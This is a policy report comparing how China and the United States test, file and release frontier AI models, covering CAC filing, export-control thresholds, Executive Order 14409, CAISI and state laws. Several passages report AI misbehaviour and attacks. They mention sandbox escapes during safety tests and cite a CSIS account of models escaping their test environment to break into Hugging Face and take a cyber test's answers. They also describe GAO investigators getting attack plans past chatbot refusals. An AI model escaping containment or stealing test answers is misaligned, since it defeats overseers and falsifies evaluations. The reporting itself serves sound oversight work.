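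The Measures do not cover research that the public cannot use. A developer can therefore train a model and use it on its own code for months without filing. In September 2026, Wang Lihong of the CAC warned about sandbox escapes that had happened during safety tests, at a stage the filing does not cover.

The Measures protect the public in China, so they also don't cover a service offered only to customers abroad. A company could sell a model in Brazil without ever filing it in China. Other Chinese laws on data and network security might still apply to what the company did inside China, and since October 2026 the export rules might apply too.

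### Texts that deal with frontier risks

Other Chinese texts do deal with the risks that the filing leaves out. They have very different legal force.

| Text | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Voluntary |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | Added by the 2025 amendment | Binding, without detailed duties for companies |
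| AI ethics review measures | 3 April 2026 | Binding, on a trial basis |
| Joint opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance |
| National standard on agent safety | No date | Planned as mandatory |
| AI lifecycle standards | November 2026 | Announced |
| Registration of listed technology exports | 16 October 2026 | Binding, interim |
| AI entries in the export catalogue | 16 October 2026 | Draft |

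The AI Safety Governance Framework covers frontier risks more fully than the other texts, but it is not binding. TC260, the CAC's standards committee, published the first version on 9 September 2024. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes that version as a declaration of principles and the second as closer to an instruction manual. Both versions sort risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and indirect effects on society.

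Version 2.0 covers much more of what Western laboratories call frontier risk. It warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

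The proposed remedies are less detailed. For weapons knowledge, the drafters propose keeping sensitive material out of the training data. For loss of control, they suggest "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. For open models, they want better assessment of how flaws spread from a base model to products built on it, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. A developer who followed these precautions would still not know what test to run on a finished model, or what score should stop it from releasing the model.

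Even so, a voluntary text matters more in China than it might elsewhere, because standards committees turn such texts into rules quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by that September, and one, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. But labelling fitted easily into the CAC's existing work on online content, and everyone can see whether a label is there. A standard for testing biological uplift would need specialists, secure facilities, and agreement on a threshold that no country has really settled.

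Version 2.0 makes a promising start by grading AI risks on three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. If the intelligence factor had measurable levels, China would have a domestic rule that depended on capability. Sheehan and Singer consider the scheme rather high-level so far. Legal 500's guide still treated Version 2.0 as the latest edition in 2026.

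Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, has plenty of legal authority but very little detail. The 2025 amendment put AI into the statute for the first time and directed the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 notes that the article creates no detailed compliance duties. A developer can't breach it by releasing a model that is good at hacking, but regulators can cite it when they write stricter rules.

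The joint opinions on agents are also general. According to Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), the three agencies took the familiar approach of speeding up development while strengthening security. The planned mandatory standard on agent safety could carry more weight than either the opinions or the recommended standard behind the filing, because mandatory standards are legally binding in the areas they cover.

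The lifecycle standards announced in November could also move some checks earlier. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 of the framework already arranges its advice by stage, with ways to roll back to an earlier version during development, checks on outside tools during deployment, and logs during operation. For frontier models, the main question is whether both sets of standards include a test of what a model can do and oblige someone to stop if it produces a certain result.

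### Ethics committees inside companies

The ethics review measures are the binding rules that come closest to covering a model before anyone outside can use it. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full unofficial translation, says MIIT and nine other agencies issued them on 3 April 2026, though Legal 500 dates them to March. The measures cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks in areas such as life and health, human dignity or public order. They apply whether or not the product is for sale and wherever its customers live.

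A company that does such work must set up an ethics committee. The project leader applies to the committee with a plan, an account of the data and algorithms, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members meet to consider the application, and the committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The committee reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. A company without an adequate committee can use an outside service centre.

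Among other things, the committee considers whether users can control and intervene in the system and whether it will work reliably in extreme situations. The review could include tests for loss of control, but the measures do not prescribe any. The organisation that wants to release the model sets up and funds the committee, though the rules require it to let the committee act independently.

Some projects also need a second expert review, organised by a government department. The list covers three types: systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour or health, models that can influence public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for situations with safety or health risks. It would probably cover an agent that ran a power station. It has no entry for models that can find software flaws or design pathogens.

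A general-purpose chatbot can influence public opinion, so it would seem to need the second, expert review. But under Article 26, that review may be unnecessary if the product already has to go through a filing or approval that has ethical compliance as a condition. A frontier chatbot could then go from the company's own committee straight to the CAC's content-security test, without a government-organised panel examining its more dangerous abilities.

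Unlike the August 2025 draft, the final rules do not mention misuse in the list of what applicants must submit, though a committee can still ask about it. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation of the draft published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applicants assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology. In the translation of the final text, they assess risks from its "expected application". Different translators worked on the two versions, so small differences in wording mean little, but it is hard to see this one as a matter of style. The omission matters because misuse is a central concern with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

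### Announcement 48: what is in force and what is a draft

The draft export catalogue is the Chinese text that sets numerical thresholds for frontier models. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published the draft in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which proposes 40 additions, 23 of them concerning AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The announcement also created a registration duty that took effect immediately.

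The additions are not final. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and no final version was known as of early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, says the final scope is still expected to follow the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also describes the changes as proposals. Law firms sometimes post articles weeks after writing them, so these dates are not conclusive, and anyone who relies on them should check the ministry's website.

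By Jincheng Tongda & Neal's count, 6 of the 23 AI entries are bans and 17 would require a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists what both groups cover. The bans would apply to certain systems for detecting deepfakes, AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents for sensitive settings such as defence. The licences would cover AI that finds software vulnerabilities, advanced agent technology, some chip designs, technology for very large computing clusters and the core technology of the largest models.

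The ban on malicious-code technology is the nearest thing in these texts to a threshold for a dangerous capability. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says it covers technology with high success rates in writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replicating. Frontier laboratories test for most of these capabilities in their own safety evaluations. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that the commerce ministry's spokesperson also gave a safety reason for the ban, saying that such tools could be used against critical infrastructure and that AI must stay under human control.

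The catalogue covers only exports. It would not prevent a developer from using the same technology in China or supplying it to a Chinese customer, although cybercrime law and other rules would still apply. None of the AI entries that Akin lists concerns helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The draft does propose banning the export of techniques that make pathogens more dangerous, but it lists them as laboratory technology in the biomedicine section.

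### How the model thresholds work

Under the draft, a model's core technology would require a licence if the model met any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, 2 trillion parameters or "world-leading" capability. Core technology means the weights, source code, architecture, important checkpoints (saved states from training) and methods that speed up training or use.

As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first level. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had passed the second level: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

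The two measures give such different results because Chinese developers build large models with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token, or piece of text. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. The last model on that list has 2.4 trillion parameters and, if its name follows Alibaba's usual pattern, 95 billion active ones. Trained on an assumed 35 trillion tokens, it would need 6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach 10²⁶, it would need around 175 trillion tokens. Developers short of chips will therefore reach the parameter threshold long before the computation threshold. The parameter threshold is also easier to avoid, since a developer can limit a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

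A model reaches the third level, "world-leading", if it is in the global top ten in evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of requests from users, safety, training efficiency or something else. Read literally, the draft could require a licence for a model because it ranks in the top ten for safety. ChinaTalk points out that the draft does not name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree.

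That makes more sense for a rule meant to protect valuable technology than for a safety rule. ChinaTalk groups the frontier-model entry with those that seem mainly about intellectual property, and the malicious-code entry with those about state security. The criteria support this reading, because a model's popularity and training efficiency are much better measures of its value to a competitor than of its ability to bring down a hospital's computers.

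Two further entries depend on a model's training data. The draft would ban the export of models that companies offer as services if they were trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", the category below. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that this could apply even if the data never left China. Important data would not count if anyone could lawfully obtain it. It would also be exempt if it made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and did not substantially improve core technical abilities in the field concerned, and if the developer had taken safeguards and kept it out of the model's answers.

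### Registration, licences and open weights

The registration duty is the part companies have to follow while the catalogue is a draft. An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or lets the owner or controller of the technology become a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October must also be registered.

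ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign ownership to Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after an NDRC-led security review. Under the new rule, such a sale would have to be registered from the start.

According to MOFCOM, the registration form mainly covers the identities of the exporter and recipient and the technology's destination, purpose and value. The ministry's summary does not mention test results. Exporters must judge for themselves whether they need to register. ChinaTalk notes that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a registration system.

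The draft would place light requirements on open-weight models. Its controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A first release of a model above the thresholds would still need a licence, but an "automatic" one, which the ministry's spokesperson described as close to "report and export at once". ITHome, citing state media, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

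Nobody knows how automatic these licences would be, because China has no established procedure for them in technology exports. Colville compares them with automatic licences for imported goods, which usually take ten working days. He expects the ministry to approve most open releases and to use the licences mainly for monitoring, but he thinks it could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. The rules might also cover more than models. His example is DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, which DeepSeek released four days after the announcement. It might count as core technology because it supports a model that was first in a popular usage ranking.

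If that happened, an export office would gain a power over open-weight releases that the CAC's filing procedure does not clearly provide. The office would have no test of its own, and the officials deciding would look at a model's size, rank and destination.

Under these rules, the requirements for a 2.4-trillion-parameter model trained on ordinary public data would depend on what its developer did with it.

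| What the developer does | Filing with the CAC | Draft export catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it only inside the company in China | Not required | Not an export |
| Runs a public chatbot in China | Required | Not an export |
| Sells API access only to customers abroad | Not required | Outside the controls |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Not required | Licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad, for users there | Not required | Automatic licence possible |
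| Publishes the weights for the first time | No clear duty | Automatic licence possible |

Selling API access abroad would require neither a filing nor an export licence. The ministry reasons that the technology stays in China and only the answers cross the border, which is sound if the aim is to protect the technology. But a foreign hacker who can query the model does not need its weights, and in that case the only pre-release review these rules provide for might be by the company's own ethics committee.

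## How the United States tests and releases models, from its orders, agreements and statutes

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires developers to show a frontier model to the government before releasing it. Federal testing is based on a presidential order, agreements between companies and a testing centre, and public pledges, none of which requires them to do so. The binding rules are state laws, which mostly require developers to disclose how they handle severe risks.

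### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the White House order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to produce a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers could share the most capable ones. Three departments lead the work: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the director of the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. Commerce acts through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI.

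Suppose a developer plans to release a new model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public in April. During development, it asks the government whether the model is likely to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials run the classified benchmark. The NSA director then consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and officials from the Department of War, and decides whether the model is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the banks and power companies get the model, so from 30 January at the earliest. The developer and the government work together to choose these early users, which the order calls "trusted partners". The developer can release the model to them on 1 March whatever the testers find, because the order gives nobody the power to delay the release.

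News reports, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, often describe the window as 30 days before public release. In this example, the public release comes a month later, and the order does not tie any review to it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still meet the order's terms.

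The order is ambiguous about the NSA director's job. It has the lead agencies determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, designating a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both and objects that one official would set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-sponsored research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Independent assessors would help with errors in the benchmark, but outsiders still couldn't see the results, and a 30-day window may not leave time for an extra assessor.

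The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department when they build the benchmark, but Commerce is not on the list of officials the NSA director consults about the determination. The department's testers, the most experienced civilian testers in the government, therefore have no guaranteed say in the order's main decision.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen would fall below the threshold, so the 30-day arrangement would not apply to it. Any government test for biological risk would have to happen under CAISI's separate agreements.

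Other parts of the order treat covered models as useful to defenders. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners because those partners are supposed to use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

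The meaning of "access" is less clear. The order requires confidentiality and protection against insiders and of intellectual property, which suggests access more sensitive than a customer's account. But it does not specify whether testers can switch off the model's safeguards, retrain it or hold its weights. The type of access greatly affects what a test can find, including for the Chinese officials who check a model through a test account.

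The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, says the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Storing details of many companies' models in federal systems would also give spies an attractive target. The order relies on existing appropriations.

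The order may not last either. Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which set some similar tasks, on his first day back in office. The 90-day draft that Trump rejected in May might not have been much stricter than the current order. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* describes submission under the draft as voluntary too. If so, Trump's main change was to shorten the 90-day period.

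### A framework that only participants can read

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been "complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified, but the White House kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

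The next day, officials went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini's sources called it the current draft, and she could not determine whether it was final. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

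Participants in the meeting also discussed open-source models, but Axios' sources did not elaborate. The order has no separate rule for these models, and its timetable suits them poorly. A developer that publishes weights may have no trusted-partner stage, since everyone gets the model on the same day. The order does not specify when the 30 days should end in that case.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

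Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible. If it were public, a developer could train its model to score just under the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities the NSA worries about most. Neither reason explains why the government would hide the confidentiality terms or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Those partners get powerful models early, which helps them commercially as well as defensively, and a company that is not chosen has no published standard it can use to challenge the decision.

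Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which goes further than the text of the order. The case for that description depends on how officials behaved that summer. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and according to Forlini it then worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6. Google said later that month that it had shown the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. A company that saw this might well hesitate to turn down an invitation. But these episodes came before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of informal pressure and show little about how the framework works.

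### CAISSI's agreements, money and directors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under its 2023 order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it early in Trump's second term. Its job is to test advanced models before and after release and to do related research.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. NIST said at the time that it would get access to both companies' major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports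 that the department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the president's AI action plan.

Within weeks, the White House told the centre to take the announcement down while officials completed the June order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Taking down the announcement did not by itself cancel any agreement, and the same people said the centre was still evaluating models internally.

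The centre receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the original of the November report mentioned earlier. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would be around $80 million. A figure of $15 million also circulates, which may include money from elsewhere, though this is a guess. The AP's figure is the better guide to regular funding because the AP describes it as an annual allocation. By either figure, the US centre has less than a fifth of the British budget and more frontier developers to deal with.

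It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April before the White House made him leave. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him by early May and resigned after a few months. On 8 November the AP reported that the centre had not had a permanent leader since then, and that the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director.

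Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who requested the June halt to the centre's public reports while they put the order into effect. He and Treasury Secretary Bessent had wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, and the order was a win for both. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group the work that the centre was already doing. A national-security memorandum published the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre.

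OpenAI sided with the centre and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also praised the quality of the centre's testing. A developer has a clear interest in supporting the centre, because a civilian body it already knows may seem less likely to delay a launch than an intelligence agency. David Sacks, then advising the White House, worried that an overzealous testing process would slow companies down whoever ran it.

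If the halt was only meant to last until the order was in place, it should have ended in August, when the White House declared the framework complete. Members of Congress began asking about the halt that month, and in November the AP found that the centre was still not publishing. The centre's work can still reach the public through a partner, as the DualChem chemistry benchmark did when Scale AI published it in late October, but its own judgements about particular models remain unpublished.

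On 12 October CNA carried a Reuters story citing a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials on each side gave accounts that favoured their own. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, while a Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around April.

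Two former officials told the AP anonymously that by November the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not confirm that the three had moved, and CAISSI was still formally part of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a tester who briefs the people in charge every week has more chance of changing a decision than one who publishes a report, but those people can also keep the findings to themselves much more easily.

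### The other testers

The NSA was working with frontier models before the June order. In May, Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, relayed American reports that the agency had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos and was testing it. NSA staff know how real intrusions work and can compare a model's performance with methods that civilian testers aren't allowed to see. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at intrusion. The order requires restrictions on how the agency uses the models it receives, but the terms are in the framework, which outsiders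 can't read.

The National Cyber Director's office seems to hold meetings and give instructions, and no public account shows it running its own tests. In late April it met with technology companies, cybersecurity firms and trade groups about the risks from Mythos and similar models. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments deployed. Testing would have been compulsory for anyone who wanted to sell to the government, without the need for a general licensing law. The June order did not include this plan.

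The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, covers nuclear and radiological risks, which CAISI would struggle to test alone. Anthropic has said that the agency began testing its models for these risks in April 2024, in a classified setting. This testing is hard to do openly because only someone with a clearance can tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, and publishing the questions with marked answers would help someone build a bomb. The agency has no named role in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, because that section deals only with cyber capabilities.

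The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, also tests models. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They sought help from two, chosen at random, with a plot to cause mass casualties with an explosive device, and from the other two with an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four platforms showed some resistance, including refusals, deleted answers and account suspensions, but investigators got usable information from each within 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable". It released the report on 18 November but withheld the prompts.

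GAO tested products already on the market, as any determined customer might use them. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the tests don't isolate how much the models added. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or rank the four. Still, GAO didn't need an agreement with the companies or permission from the White House, and it published at a time when CAISI could not.

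### The Accord, the embedded evaluators and the Super Intelligence Force

After the summer's hacking incidents, testing came to rely more on the companies' own promises. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Such evaluators could see how a laboratory used a model before any release. China's filing does not cover that period, and the 30-day window covers only the end of it. But the pledges have no legal force. The AP notes that companies can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn wonders what role is left for government testing if companies choose their own examiners.

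Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment (whether they act as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks, throughout training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A board committee should receive reports on the monitoring and both checks, and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

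The structure resembles financial auditing and has a similar weakness, which is that the company hires the auditor. The two-page text creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding, but by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

Officials and companies agreed on some dates when they met on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but they won't necessarily learn what the auditor was allowed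 to test or what it found.

The task force in those talks is Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Trump described its task as coordinating federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

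None of the four runs a civilian laboratory that tests models, though the NSA belongs to the intelligence community that Clayton oversees. Ferguson's place could matter because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an independent audit but never held one might face a case. This use of the FTC's existing power is speculative, and the Accord does not provide for it.

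The force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The force is also expected to look at how companies report breaches and hacks by AI systems, and how the government could better respond using its existing powers. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued to the AP that choosing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

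### State laws

California's SB 53 has been binding since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure China's commerce ministry later put in its draft export catalogue. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million.

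California officials don't test the model or approve its release. A developer that found an alarming ability could still release the model if it had described its approach honestly and followed it. The law's advantage over the Accord, which is only a promise, is that companies are legally required to follow the safety procedures they publish.

New York's RAISE Act, which is also binding, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Like California's law, it does not require models to pass a government test.

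These laws may not remain in their present form. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns a different subject, but the case shows the administration is willing to fight the states in court.

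### Congress and the orders since June

Several proposals would make testing compulsory or more formal. The Congressional Research Service cites two of them in its July briefing. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require some AI models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. Neither had become law by early December.

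The elections of 3 November improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks and wants legislation quickly. But the new Congress does not meet until January, incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a special AI panel that might take over their jurisdiction, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Hearings and subpoenas are more likely to come first, and they could reveal more about the secret framework than the White House has.

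The administration has not replaced Executive Order 14409. The best-known later order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), or Executive Order 14434, changed the government's vocabulary but created no new duty to test models. It requires agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents that statutes don't govern, which is why the testing centre has a new name.

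### The two systems side by side

The table shows the main formal arrangements as of early December 2026. The Chinese column mostly describes the filing for services offered to the public. The American column covers several bodies that don't share a procedure.

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The developer or a firm it pays; the CAC can add its own questions | Developers; CAISSI by agreement; an NSA-led group for cyber; the nuclear security agency for nuclear risks |
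| For what? | Mainly content security | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks |
| What triggers a test? | Launch of a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | An agreement or a developer's request; designation as "covered" for the 30-day window |
| Is submission compulsory? | Yes, for those services | No |
| What access do testers get? | Test accounts and an API; historically no weights | Up to 30 days' early access to covered models; the kind of access is not public |
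| Who can delay release? | The CAC, by not accepting a filing; the commerce ministry for some exports, if the draft catalogue takes effect | Nobody under Executive Order 14409; the Commerce Department in some cases, through export controls |
| Who publishes results? | The CAC lists accepted filings | Developers, and GAO in its audit; CAISSI stopped publishing assessments in June 2026 |
| Who informs the leadership? | The CAC's director, through Cai Qi, on the organisation chart | The National Cyber Director and the science adviser; the Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff |

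## What Chinese technical bodies can evaluate, from their test reports

Several Chinese institutes test AI models for severe risks, using methods much like those of government testers in Britain and the United States. But their published tests mostly cover models already on the market, and the institutes can't stop a release. No public report describes a Chinese state body testing an unreleased frontier model with its safeguards switched off.

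### What a government needs in order to test

A government needs specialists first, because a layperson can't tell a dangerous answer from a plausible but wrong one. A virologist can judge whether a suggested protocol would grow a virus or ruin the sample. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with such specialists. It found that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that in 2025 they began completing cyber tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. Specialists who evaluate answers about nuclear weapons also need security clearances.

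Testers need early access to the model, both with and without its safeguards. They test it with safeguards on to learn what an ordinary customer could get from it, and with safeguards off to learn what someone could get from it after stealing it or altering its published weights.

They also need secure facilities. The Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a cyber test. Anyone who gives a capable model hacking tools has to plan for such an escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a separate subject from the evaluations.

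Testers need computing power to run each task many times, because a few runs can miss a real ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one of every 20 runs on average. Testers who ran the task ten times would see no successes about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). With 50 runs, that falls to about 8 per cent. A single run can take hours, and a proper test has many tasks.

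Finally, someone needs a mandate to decide which results are too dangerous and what the developer must then do, and Executive Order 14409 gives no one that mandate.

### The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains its own models, has published the most detailed Chinese tests for severe risks. In July 2025 it released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework is voluntary for developers and separate from TC260's Safety Governance Framework.

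The framework breaks a risk down into the setting in which a model operates, the person or thing that might cause harm, and the model's abilities. A model that writes working attack code is more worrying if a criminal gang can run it unobserved than if a bank's security team uses it through a monitored account.

The two kinds of threshold are red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen.

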